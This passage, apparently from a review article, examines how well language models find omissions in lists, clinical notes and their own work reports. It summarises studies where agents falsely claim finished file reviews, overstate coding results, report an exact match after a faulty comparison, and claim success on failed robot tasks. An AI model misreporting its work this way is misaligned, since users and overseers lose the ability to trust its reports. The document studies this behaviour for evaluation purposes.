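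Even a perfect score on the benchmark would not show that a model can audit a list. Fu and colleagues warn that it covers only deleted text, not subtler omissions such as a missing step in an argument. The model is also given the complete original, which a user asking "What did you miss?" can't provide.

### Planted omissions in synonym lists

In the review experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model had no original to compare the list against. For each of 240 meanings in WordNet, it reviewed three versions of a proposed list of synonyms: the complete list, the list with two wrong words added, and the list with two right words deleted. The wrong words were plausible, such as antonyms or words for a broader category. The model replied with words to remove and words to add.

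The last two columns of the table show how many changes the models made to the complete lists, which needed none.

| Model | Planted over-inclusions caught | Planted omissions recovered | Removals per complete list | Additions per complete list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.6% | 10.0% | 2.06 | 1.10 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.0% | 14.8% | 1.83 | 1.18 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86.0% | 37.5% | 1.09 | 5.46 |

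The two smaller models caught over-inclusions six to seven times as often as they recovered omissions. They did add words, about one to each complete list, but rarely the right ones. The 72B model recovered many more of the deleted words, but it also added over five words to the average complete list. Some of the added words may be real synonyms that WordNet lacks, so the last column probably overstates the number of mistakes.

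The models were also worse at finding over-inclusions than the second column suggests. The complete lists had only three to eight words, and the 7B model removed about two words per list on average. A model that removes that many words from every list will catch many planted errors without being good at telling right words from wrong ones.

In another part of the study, the same three models wrote synonym lists from scratch and named about 36%, 45% and 58% of WordNet's words. When they reviewed lists with words deleted, they recovered only 10%, 15% and 38% of the deleted words. The models could apparently think of many words when writing a new list that they missed when repairing an old one.

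The comparison is not entirely fair, because more than three quarters of the entries on the new lists were not in WordNet's answer. Still, asking for a new list in a separate session and comparing it with the old one may be better than asking what the old one lacks. The user then has to look up the items that appear only on the new list.

Models can probably find planted omissions, like other planted errors, more easily than their own. A tester may delete an item that the model would readily think of, whereas the items missing from a model's own list are ones it failed to produce. Testers should therefore include some real omissions too. If the model doesn't name one of these, testers can ask about that item directly, alongside decoys, to check whether the model recognizes it, since a model can't be expected to notice the absence of an item it doesn't recognize.

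### Correcting for false alarms

Synonyms are a matter of judgment, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment on word lists with simple spelling rules. They gave the reviewer, GPT-5.1, all 15 candidate words, the rule and a proposed answer. It could find any omission by checking each word against the rule.

There were 114 lists. With two words deleted from each, GPT-5.1 had 228 omissions to find, and it named about 145 of them:

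detection rate = 145/228 = 0.636

This looks respectable until we see what it did to the complete lists. It proposed additions to about 62 of the 114:

false-alarm rate = 62/114 = 0.544

net detection = 0.636 − 0.544 = 0.092

The 95% interval, −0.013 to 0.197, includes zero. The next table gives the same calculation for over-inclusions, and for the synonym lists with the same reviewer.

| Lists and planted fault | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Net detection | 95% interval |
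|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling rules, over-inclusions | 94.3% | 64.0% | 0.303 | 0.215 to 0.395 |
| Spelling rules, omissions | 63.6% | 54.4% | 0.092 | −0.013 to 0.197 |
| Synonyms, over-inclusions | 85.8% | 65.4% | 0.204 | 0.133 to 0.273 |
| Synonyms, omissions | 56.9% | 84.2% | −0.273 | −0.337 to −0.208 |

On the spelling lists, GPT-5.1's detection rate was only about one and a half times as high for over-inclusions as for omissions. It exceeded the false-alarm rate by 30 percentage points for over-inclusions and by 9 for omissions. Chen and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 detected over-inclusions well above its false-alarm rate, but that its detection rate for omissions could not be distinguished from its false-alarm rate.

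However, this measure understates how well a model notices omissions, because it counts detections by word but false alarms by list. A reviewer that added one random word to every list would have a false-alarm rate of 100%, but it would name a given missing word only about one time in ten, because it would be choosing from about ten candidates. Its net detection would therefore be far below zero. GPT-5.1 found many of the missing words, but it also proposed additions to more than half of the lists that needed none.

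If both rates counted lists, they would show whether GPT-5.1 could tell an incomplete list from a complete one. Chen and colleagues don't report how many of the damaged lists received at least one addition, but the share must be between 63.6% and 100%. Net detection by this measure is therefore between 0.09 and 0.46 for omissions and, by the same reasoning, between 0.30 and 0.36 for over-inclusions. These ranges overlap, so the results on the spelling lists don't show which kind of damage GPT-5.1 recognized better. On the synonym lists, even the highest possible figure for omissions (0.16) is below the lowest for over-inclusions (0.20).

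The exact values also vary between runs. An earlier run of the spelling test gave net detection of about 0.28 for over-inclusions and 0.04 for omissions. GPT-5.1 was the only reviewer in this part of the study, apparently with reasoning off. Low-effort reasoning almost eliminated the model's difficulty writing such lists, so it might also improve the model's reviews. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether telling the reviewer the correct number of items would help.

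Reasoning can also increase false alarms, though. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested whether open models that process both images and text could recognize news previews that were misleading because of what they left out. Ordinary models often missed the misleading previews. Reasoning models caught more of them but also wrongly flagged more of the sound ones. If the study had included only misleading previews, reasoning would have looked like a clear improvement.

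### What repeated reviews do to a list

A user may ask a model to check the same list several times. If each review only removes wrong entries, precision rises and recall stays where it was. Chen and colleagues write this as:

new list = old list − entries removed

new precision ≥ old precision, and new recall = old recall

For example, suppose a list has 12 of the 20 river bridges and eight wrong entries, and that each review finds half of the wrong entries that remain:

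| | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After one review | 12 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| After two reviews | 12 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After three reviews | 12 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

After each review, a user who checks a few entries will find fewer mistakes, but the same eight bridges are still missing. Even if the reviews removed every wrong entry, F1 could not rise above 0.75.

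The formula overestimates the performance of the models in the experiment, because they also removed correct entries. If each review in the example removed one correct bridge along with the wrong ones, the list would have nine correct bridges and one wrong entry after three reviews. Precision would rise to 0.90, but recall would fall to 0.45, and F1 would be back at 0.60.

Reviews that also add items can raise recall, as the 72B model's results suggest, but they may add many wrong entries. Testers should therefore record precision and recall after every review and score removals and additions separately.

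Chen and colleagues also describe a school assessment system in which language models wrote questions with answer keys and then reviewed the keys over several rounds. With each round, over-inclusions became less common and omissions more common. Removing only wrong answers would not have changed the number of omissions, so the reviews may have removed some right answers too. When fill-in questions failed a later quality check, the checker attributed 316 failures to omissions in the key and 33 to over-inclusions.

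This ratio of about ten to one is weak evidence because it depends on an unreliable automatic grader. When the grader regraded fill-in questions it had failed before, it failed them again only 25% of the time.

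## Checking named items instead of asking what is missing

A model asked "What did you miss?" has to think of each missing name itself, which is the step where models do worst. If an outside source supplies the names, the model only has to check whether each one is on the list.

### From one open question to many closed ones

Suppose the user can get the city's register of bridges. The audit then has four steps:

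1. In a new session, have a model extract every item from the source that might fit the request. It shouldn't see the list yet, because the list could influence what it looks for.
2. Remove items that don't fit, such as canal bridges, and merge duplicates.
3. For each remaining item, ask whether it is on the list. The answer should be yes or no, with the matching entry if there is one.
4. Look up each absent item before adding it.

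The first bridge list had 12 of the 20 river bridges. If the register contains 19 of the 20, including those 12, the third step produces 12 yeses and seven noes, so the audit finds seven of the eight omissions. It can't find the eighth because the register lacks that bridge too. The user can also estimate the list's recall as 12/19, or 63%, which is close to the true 60%.

When names are consistent, a short program can do the third step more reliably than a model. A model is more useful when the source is prose or the names vary.

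Models can miss omissions even when they have the source, if they are asked an open question about what is missing. The models in AbsenceBench had the complete original and still failed to list many of the deleted lines.

### Clinical notes with one planted fault

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, by Sebastian Fox, Luke Markham and colleagues, compares two ways of checking medical notes with a model: asking what is missing, and checking item by item. AI "scribes" listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note, and a second model, the judge, can then read the transcript and the note and flag problems. In three published human audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in such notes.

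The researchers couldn't use clinicians' own notes as an answer key, because all 98 that they checked differed from the transcript in some important way, according to their automated audit. Instead, they had a model extract the facts from each transcript, had other models check those facts, and repaired the notes to match. On consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the extraction recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had recorded.

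They then made 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted fault. The copy lacked a fact in 298 pairs and had an added or altered fact in the other 202. Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place. Only 71 of 126 attempts to remove every trace passed verification.

The main tests used 495 of the pairs, with 293 omissions. In 150 of these, no trace of the fact remained in the note. In 86, a fragment remained, and in 57, the full fact still appeared elsewhere in the note.

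### Results with the open question

The eight judge designs varied in three ways. The judge checked either accuracy alone or both accuracy and completeness, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and did this either once or eight times. All the designs used the same GPT model with reasoning off.

Fox and colleagues first measured how often a judge scored the faulty note below its clean version, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

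A real user has only one version of the note, so the researchers also counted how often each judge flagged single notes. The table shows four of the designs, and its second and third columns give the scores for telling the two versions apart.

| What the judge did | Added or altered content | Omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
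| Accuracy and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Accuracy and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Of these four, the second judge found the most omissions, but it also flagged nearly a third of the clean notes. None of the eight designs had a net detection above about 0.10.

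People may not have the same weakness. In an earlier study of AI-drafted messages to patients, doctors caught omissions and factual errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each. But that was a different task, and Fox and colleagues didn't test human reviewers on their own notes.

### Rewording, voting and prompt optimization

One judge from Composo, the evaluation-tools company where Fox works, has an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction reduced the share of omissions the judge found from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report important omissions raised the share to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% with all three wordings, so explicitly telling a judge to look for omissions is worthwhile. But that rate is above the 10% limit the researchers set for a usable judge.

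Combining eight answers instead of using one improved the score for telling versions apart by only 0.036 on average.

The researchers also tried GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on practice cases, has a model study the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the new version if it scores better. Starting from the best of the eight designs, GEPA produced a prompt that scored 0.004 higher on new cases, far less than the normal variation between runs.

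An earlier GEPA search had produced a prompt that told the judge to list the transcript's facts and then check each one. This prompt also did poorly at first, finding 23.0% of omissions with 21.9% false alarms. But the judge ran with reasoning off and a 1,024-token limit, which left little room to list and check dozens of facts.

The open question worked better with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found 19.9% of omissions with only 2.1% false alarms when using the third design in the table. It was still much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content, scoring 0.68 and 0.96 respectively at telling versions apart. Users can't turn its reasoning off completely, so a small amount of reasoning may explain part of the improvement.

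### Two ways of checking each fact

Fox and colleagues' first successful method was a pipeline of separate steps. A model extracts about 39 facts from the transcript without seeing the note. Another model removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the importance of the rest. The judge then marks each fact as present, partly present or absent, and a model rechecks those marked absent. The pipeline flags a note if any critical fact is absent.

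It found 24.6% of the omissions (72 of 293) and flagged 2.7% of the clean notes (3 of 112).

The rule for turning the marks into a flag had a large effect on how many omissions were found. On a subset of the notes, the rule about critical facts found 20.6% of omissions, while flagging notes that covered a low share of the facts found 7.6% with the same false-alarm rate. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes that share, which averaged 95.3% for clean notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission.

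The rule also can't be too broad. When the researchers extended it to facts of medium importance, it found 59.0% of omissions but flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because a good note leaves out some details. The same problem would arise with a request for the main objections to a proposal, but not with a request for every bridge, because every bridge belongs on the list.

The researchers tested whether the list of facts was enough by itself by giving it to an ordinary judge but still asking for one overall score. On the same subset, the judge's score for telling versions apart rose from 0.570 to 0.634. A simpler version of the pipeline, with a separate verdict on each fact, scored 0.786. A user with a checklist should therefore ask for a verdict on every entry, not just paste it in and ask whether anything is missing.

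The second method was the earlier GEPA prompt with reasoning set to high and a limit of 12,000 tokens. In a single call, the judge lists the facts, checks them and scores the note. Any score below 10 counts as a flag. By majority vote over three runs, this method found 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms.

It costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline when there is one note per consultation ($0.046 compared with $0.45). But its flag is only a number, so a doctor would have to reread the note against the transcript to find the missing fact, which the pipeline identifies.

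### How much of the gain comes from listing the facts?

The second method's success is weaker evidence for listing the facts than it seems, because the plain open question, with the same amount of reasoning, told versions apart just as well (0.670 compared with 0.669). The GEPA prompt's advantage was that nearly every clean note scored a perfect 10, which made a simple cutoff possible. Fox and colleagues didn't test whether the plain question with high reasoning would allow the same cutoff on the GPT model.

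On Gemini, it did so even with minimal reasoning. When every score below 10 counted as a flag, the plain question found 44.9% of omissions with 9.6% false alarms. The GEPA prompt, run on a subset of the notes, found 34.4% with 6.4% false alarms. These figures don't show a clear advantage for either prompt.

The pipeline's lead was also smaller with Gemini as the judge. With both methods at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, it found 22.1% of omissions, compared with 16.5% for the plain question. It was still clearly better at telling versions apart (0.82 versus 0.67). The case for checking each fact separately is therefore strongest for a judge without reasoning, and a stronger judge may gain less from it.

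The test may also be circular, because the pipeline extracts facts from transcripts in much the same way as the researchers did when they built it. They respond that a simpler fact-checking method with different prompts distinguished versions about as well (0.801). However, that method flagged almost every clean note because it treated each of about 62 unfiltered facts as necessary.

A physician who was one of the paper's authors also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best open-question judge disagreed. The physician did not know which judge had given which verdict, and sided with the pipeline on all ten.

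### What both methods miss

Even the better method missed nearly two thirds of the omissions. It found 53.3% of those that left no trace and 27.9% of those that left a fragment. When the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, it found only 4 of 57 omissions, close to its false alarm rate, and the pipeline found none.

Even if these notes count as complete, a reader could miss the remaining statement, which was under a different heading in 55 of 61 such pairs in the full set. For example, a doctor who checks only the allergy section could overlook an allergy mentioned in the treatment plan. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but haven't tested this.

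The pipeline was also poor at detecting added or altered content, scoring 0.66 at telling versions apart, compared with 0.94 for the best open-question judge. An invented statement doesn't remove any of the expected facts, so the pipeline has little basis for detecting it. A list audit therefore needs a second pass in which the reviewer looks up each list entry in the source.

### Results on real notes

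Fox and colleagues then tested the judges on 261 notes from three commercial scribes. A panel of models had verified at least one omission in 87 of the notes and found no problems in the other 174. The table compares the results with those on the constructed notes at the same cutoffs.

| Method | Constructed notes: omissions found | Constructed notes: false alarms | Real notes: omissions found | Real notes: false alarms |
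|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best open-question judge | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both fact-checking methods found many more omissions, but their false-alarm rates rose seven- or eightfold. Real notes leave out more facts than the constructed ones, and the pipeline marked 2.0 facts per note as absent, up from 1.1. Some of the false alarms are probably real omissions that the panel missed. Some of the successes may also be luck, because many of the 87 notes had other errors that could have caused the single call's low score.

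With a cutoff of 8 instead of 10, the single call found 32.2% of omissions with 5.2% false alarms. A tester who uses a score should therefore choose the cutoff using the kind of text the judge will check. The pipeline's flags were still specific, and in 34 of the 45 notes it correctly flagged, it named the same omission as the panel, according to a rough comparison of the wording.

In these tests, the judges had the transcript to check against and reviewed notes presented as someone else's work, so none of the tests is a self-audit. A model that reviews its own list in the same conversation may be more lenient, as GPT-5 was with its own code.

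### A simple question that worked

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. They found that a simple method was surprisingly effective at identifying what an answer leaves out. The abstract of the version published in July 2026 repeats this result.

They compared three ways to check an answer against background texts:

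- The first splits the answer and the texts into single statements and tests which statements imply which others.
- The second writes questions about the texts, answers them from each text and from the answer under review, and compares the results.
- The third, called "end-to-end", gives a model everything at once and asks what the answer covers and what it misses.

Each method produces a set of covered statements and a set of missing ones. The completeness score is the number covered divided by the total.

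The researchers tested the methods with five open models on two datasets. WikiContradict pairs Wikipedia passages that disagree, and people have labeled 1,200 answers by whether they reflect both passages, one or neither. In ConflictBank, the answer under review is a single statement that agrees with some of four artificial texts and conflicts with the rest.

The best end-to-end version, using Llama 4, matched the labels 85% of the time on average across the datasets, compared with 81% for the best question-based version. The first method did worse than both. But the question-based method clearly beat end-to-end on ConflictBank for three of the five models, and it depended less on the choice of model.

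The prompts help reconcile the two studies. In the end-to-end method, which Dejl and colleagues call simple, the model must go through the background texts and list covered and missing statements separately. This is much closer to the single call in the clinical study than to the open question. They compared this itemized method with two more elaborate ones, and did not ask for only an overall verdict in any of the three. In the clinical study, too, the single call flagged more omissions than the pipeline.

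Their task was probably also easier. The model received summaries of a few texts and a specific question, so a missing answer would stand out more than one missing fact out of 38 from a consultation. Dejl and colleagues noticed that the end-to-end method was more easily distracted by irrelevant details in the longer ConflictBank texts.

The scoring was more forgiving when an answer reflected only one of the two Wikipedia passages, because any completeness score between 0 and 1 then counted as a match. Suppose one passage says that a bridge opened in 1894, the other says 1896, and the answer gives only 1894. A method that lists 1894 as covered and the bridge's color as missing gets 0.5, which counts as a match even though the method missed 1896. The scoring was stricter for answers that reflected both passages, since a single false alarm would bring the score below 1. The study combined all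 these cases into one rate, so that rate can't be compared with the detection and false-alarm rates in the clinical study.

Completeness scores from different methods aren't comparable. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, gpt-oss-120b's answers scored 0.71 with the question-based method and 0.83 with the end-to-end one, probably because the question-based method split the texts into more facts. The scores also depend on the quality of the source, because an answer that correctly leaves out a false claim in the source will look incomplete.

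### When there is no source

Without a source, the candidates have to come from the model's memory. Models are better at judging names than at listing them. Pooling several of a model's lists and having it judge each name separately did not close this gap, although Chen and colleagues had predicted it would. The filtered sets had an F1 of only 0.13 to 0.21, no better than a single attempt.

One problem is that the filter can't add a name that was on none of the lists. Another is that a filter that works well on a balanced test can fail on a pool that is mostly wrong. Chen and colleagues give the formula:

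precision = b × t / (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the share of candidates that belong, t is the share of right candidates the model accepts, and f is the share of wrong candidates it accepts. Suppose a model accepts 90% of right candidates and 20% of wrong ones. If half the candidates are right, the precision of the accepted candidates is 0.82. If only a tenth are right, precision falls to 0.33, because out of every 100 candidates the model accepts 9 right ones and 18 wrong ones.

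Chen and colleagues use the formula to explain why listing is harder than judging when the model has no candidates to choose from, but the formula applies equally to a filter. Looking up each pooled name would avoid the problem because a lookup doesn't depend on the model's memory.

### Testing the checker with a known answer

Even one piece of outside evidence can help a lot. Chen and colleagues had models write test suites, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. The suites wrongly rejected 58–92% of correct programs, often because they tested for requirements that were not in the task.

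The researchers then ran each suite on a program they knew was correct and discarded any suite that rejected it. This reduced false rejections to 5% or less for most models, but left only 5–39% of the suites. False rejections rose from 1.0% to 6.4% when the correct programs came from models outside the Qwen family.

A suite can also survive by testing nothing, as 43% of the weakest model's surviving suites did. A tester therefore needs both known wrong and known correct programs, just as an audit needs both planted errors and clean controls.

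The researchers repaired many of the discarded suites by running a correct program on the inputs the models had chosen and replacing any wrong expected output with the program's actual output. This produced 3.3 to 10.6 times as many usable suites, which still rejected at least 94% of wrong programs. The models had apparently chosen good inputs but worked out the expected outputs badly.

A user can test a list audit in a similar way by adding two names for the model to check, a bridge they know crosses the river and a decoy. If the model gets either one wrong, its other verdicts need checking too.

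The user can also look for known bridges on the list itself. If any is missing, the list is incomplete, but even a list that has them all may have large gaps. A list that contains 60% of the bridges has about a 22% chance of including all of three bridges chosen at random (0.6³), and a better chance if the three are famous. To be 95% confident that a list contains at least 90% of the bridges, the user would have to check 29 randomly chosen ones and find them all on it.

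## Checking a model's report on its own work

A list usually contains no sign of what is missing from it, but longer tasks leave more evidence. Many models now work as agents, which take many steps, such as opening files, running commands and searching, before writing a final report. The software around the model logs these steps. If an agent claims to have read 20 files, a user can check the log to see whether it opened them, even without knowing the subject.

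### What the log can reveal

Suppose a city gives an agent 20 inspection reports, one per bridge, and asks it to read them all and list the serious defects. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Log | Final report | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 15 files opened | Lists defects and names the five unread files | Disclosed gap |
| 15 files opened | Lists defects without mentioning the unread files | Undisclosed gap |
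| 15 files opened | Claims that the agent read all 20 files | False claim |
| 20 files opened, one of which describes a cracked beam | Leaves out the cracked beam | Missed defect |

An agent that has opened only 15 files can identify and report the gap from its own record by comparing the files it received with those it opened. But if it read about the cracked beam and left it out, the record shows no unfinished step. The agent may not have recognized the crack as serious, in which case it wouldn't know there was an omission to report.

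The log shows what information the agent received, but it can't show whether the agent noticed all of it. An agent working through 500 files may lose track of which ones it has opened, so if it skips some and doesn't report it, that doesn't prove it intended to deceive.

### File reviews with unread files

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, compared reports with logs for 1,140 reviews by twelve models. They used five tasks:

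- a security audit of a billing service (100 files)
- a review of the setup of a company's servers (100 files)
- a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files)
- a check of a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- a work plan for a software team, drawn from its backlog (519 documents)

The files for each task fit within the context window of each of the eight proprietary models. Each model did each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three tasks involving code. The agents were prompted to report how they had scoped their reviews, so an agent that didn't mention unread files left out something the user had asked for.

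A program counted a file as opened if at least one line found only in that file had reached the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each final report with the list of opened files. It sorted the incomplete reviews into those that admitted the gap, those that didn't mention it and those that falsely claimed to be complete. Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups "misleading".

Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the reviews. They claimed that 52.8% of these incomplete reviews were complete and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. The table shows eight of the models, and its last three columns are shares of each model's incomplete reviews.

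| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Left out the gap | Claimed to be complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 24.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5.1% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3.8% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24.4% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35.0% | 13.3% | 51.7% |
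| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33% | 14.9% | 22.4% | 62.7% |

Across the twelve models, the share of reports that were misleading ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok 4.6 would have looked the most honest if the study had counted only false claims, but it usually didn't mention the gap. A test of honesty therefore needs to count omissions as well as false statements.

If an agent had read one line of each file and claimed to have read them all in full, the test would not have counted that as a false claim. Only 19.3% of all reviews covered every line, and of the reviews that opened every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

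### Whether the unread files mattered

An agent might skip files because it has good reason to think them irrelevant. To test this, Smyth and colleagues planted one to four defects in each task, such as a billing service that stores full card numbers. They recorded every line an agent would need to read to find each defect. The next table shows how often the agents failed to report the defects.

| Type of review | Planted defects missed |
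|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.4% |
| Left out the gap | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed to be complete | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened every file. Reviews that admitted a gap missed even more, so an honest report does not mean the review was thorough, though it does let the user know to look further. Part of the difference between the groups comes from the tasks, because the proofs had more admissions and their defects were harder to find.

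Agents reported 83.2% of the defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they hadn't. These rates imply that about a fifth of the unreported defects were in text an agent had read in full. The log can't show whether the agent overlooked these defects or noticed them and left them out of its report.

The tasks also overstate how often agents mislead users in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues designed them to be demanding, partly because smaller sets of files did not reliably produce the behavior. They refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the results worse for Claude models.

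### Dividing the work among subagents

Some agents can hand parts of a task to subagents, separate copies of a model with their own sessions. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews with six Claude and GPT models, requiring subagents in half and prohibiting them in the rest.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that opened every file | 43.0% | 67.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
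| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |

With subagents, the chance that a user would receive a misleading report fell by about a third, because far fewer reviews were incomplete. The user also learned of more defects. Subagents appear to make reporting worse if we look only at the incomplete reviews.

The main agent may not have known about some of the remaining gaps. It usually receives a summary from each subagent rather than the full log, so a false claim in a summary can pass into the final report. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes its tests of the model, that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". Users should therefore check the subagents' logs as well as the main agent's.

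The wording of the request may also matter a lot. With the original prompts, Claude Opus 5 never used subagents and opened every file in 39 of 100 reviews. When the prompt prohibited subagents and told it to do all of the work itself, the number rose to 72. The three GPT models, which hadn't used subagents either, also opened every file more often with this instruction. The study didn't set out to test the wording, but explicitly asking for all of the work is an easy precaution.

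### Reports from real coding sessions

Agents also make unsupported claims in everyday work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) studied conversations in SWE-chat, a public collection of software developers' exchanges with coding agents. They call a claim about the agent's work unfaithful if the agent's records contradict or don't support it.

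They used two sets of reports for different purposes. To find out what kinds of unfaithful claims agents make, they collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims, a few of which fit more than one category:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent reported that all changes were in place after updating one form, but other controls on the page still had the old design |
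| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported that the number of pending tasks had risen from 6 to 14, when it had added four |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
| Evidence attributed to the wrong thing | 8.3% | An agent reported that a new fix was working, based on a test of the previous version |

The most common of the eleven narrower types was overstated completeness, with 110 claims (32.4%). In each, an agent said it had covered a whole set of items or requirements when part was missing.

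Many of the false claims accompanied real work. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so it had not delivered the requested change. A user who checked only that the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

Every case behind these percentages had to contain an unfaithful claim, so they don't show how often agents make one. They also leave out claims that no user challenged and errors that the agent never admitted. To estimate the frequency, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of sessions and checked 435 reports. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37.24%) and two or more in 100. The true share may be higher, since some claims couldn't be confirmed or ruled out from the records. But the figure includes small errors as well as serious ones, and the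 logs come from developers who chose to publish them.

### Having another model read the log

A developer who has to read the whole log saves little effort by having a model do the work. Yang and colleagues therefore built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and check each one against the log. They compared it with the same model given the log and simply asked to find any unfaithful claims in the report.

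| Method | Unfaithful claims flagged | Faithful claims flagged | Net detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 59.7% | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 2.2% | 0.85 |

The rates are calculated per claim, so the faithful claims include some from reports that also contain errors. FaithDetector flagged more of the unfaithful claims and fewer of the faithful ones than the plain request did. As with the clinical notes, checking items one by one worked better than asking an open question. The plain request still did fairly well, perhaps because the model had a definite record, the log, to check each claim against.

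The comparison may favor FaithDetector, because the same researchers designed its checks and labeled the claims. They warn that their labels and the detector may share errors. In both methods a separate session did the checking, so neither is a self-audit in the usual sense.

### Failed tasks that ended in a claim of success

Researchers can also use logs to check whether an agent saw signs of failure before it reported success. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks with automatic grading. Kimi K3 failed 45 of 63 tasks when it ran in openJiuwen, a framework that connects models to tools, and the researchers inspected those failures. Thirty-five of the failed runs ended with a final report, and in all 35 the agent claimed to have verified every requirement.

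In three of these runs, the agent had noticed a discrepancy but blamed it on something outside its own work, such as a fault in its test. Each time, the grader later failed the item with the discrepancy. The other 32 reports could be honest mistakes, because the agents couldn't see the grader's tests and had to write their own.

One task was to build a simulated game console whose picture matched a reference exactly. Kimi built its own model of the console for comparison but couldn't get the two pictures to match. It then compared frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the console, found no differences and reported an exact match. The framework prompted it to check all the requirements again. It spent seven more turns rechecking, but used the same faulty comparison and reached the same conclusion. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440.

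The framework asked the agent to check again in 54 of the 63 tasks, but this request didn't decide the result in any of the six matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues read closely. Such a request is unlikely to help if the agent repeats a bad test.

The 35 reports also can't show how often Kimi is right when it claims to have verified everything, because the researchers chose them from failed runs. If all 18 successful runs ended with the same claim, it was false in 35 of 53 runs, or about two thirds. If fewer did, the claim was false in a larger share of the runs that made it.

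In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents controlled robot arms and had to decide when they had finished a task. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, claimed success in 82.1% of its failed simulated attempts. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, did so in 70.9% of its own.

The researchers showed a model in a new session the final camera images from many of these falsely claimed successes, which the agents had already received. The new session recognized 70.2% of Claude Code's failures and 80.9% of Codex's, so the images usually contained enough evidence to identify the failure. These figures don't measure how often the new session would doubt a real success. The agents had made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

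### Why the rates can't be compared

These studies chose their cases in very different ways:

| Reports counted | Result |
|---|---|
| Incomplete reviews in five demanding file-review tasks | 80.4% were misleading |
| Random sample of reports from public coding sessions | 37.24% had at least one unfaithful claim |
| Unfaithful claims that a user challenged and the agent admitted | 32.4% overstated completeness |
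| Final reports from one model's failed command-line tasks | 100% claimed to have verified every requirement |
| Failed robot attempts by two agents | 82.1% and 70.9% ended in a claim of success |

The figure for file reviews excludes every review in which the agent opened all the files, whereas the random sample includes reports on successful work. The first two rows therefore don't show that agents mislead users twice as often when they review files as when they write code.

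Even the same runs can produce very different rates of false reporting. In the robot tests, Claude Code claimed success after 82.1% of its failures, but only 26.0% of its claims of success were false, because most of its attempts succeeded. The 26.0% is more useful for deciding whether to believe a claim, and the 82.1% for estimating how many failures an honest agent would have reported.

### Training a model to admit mistakes

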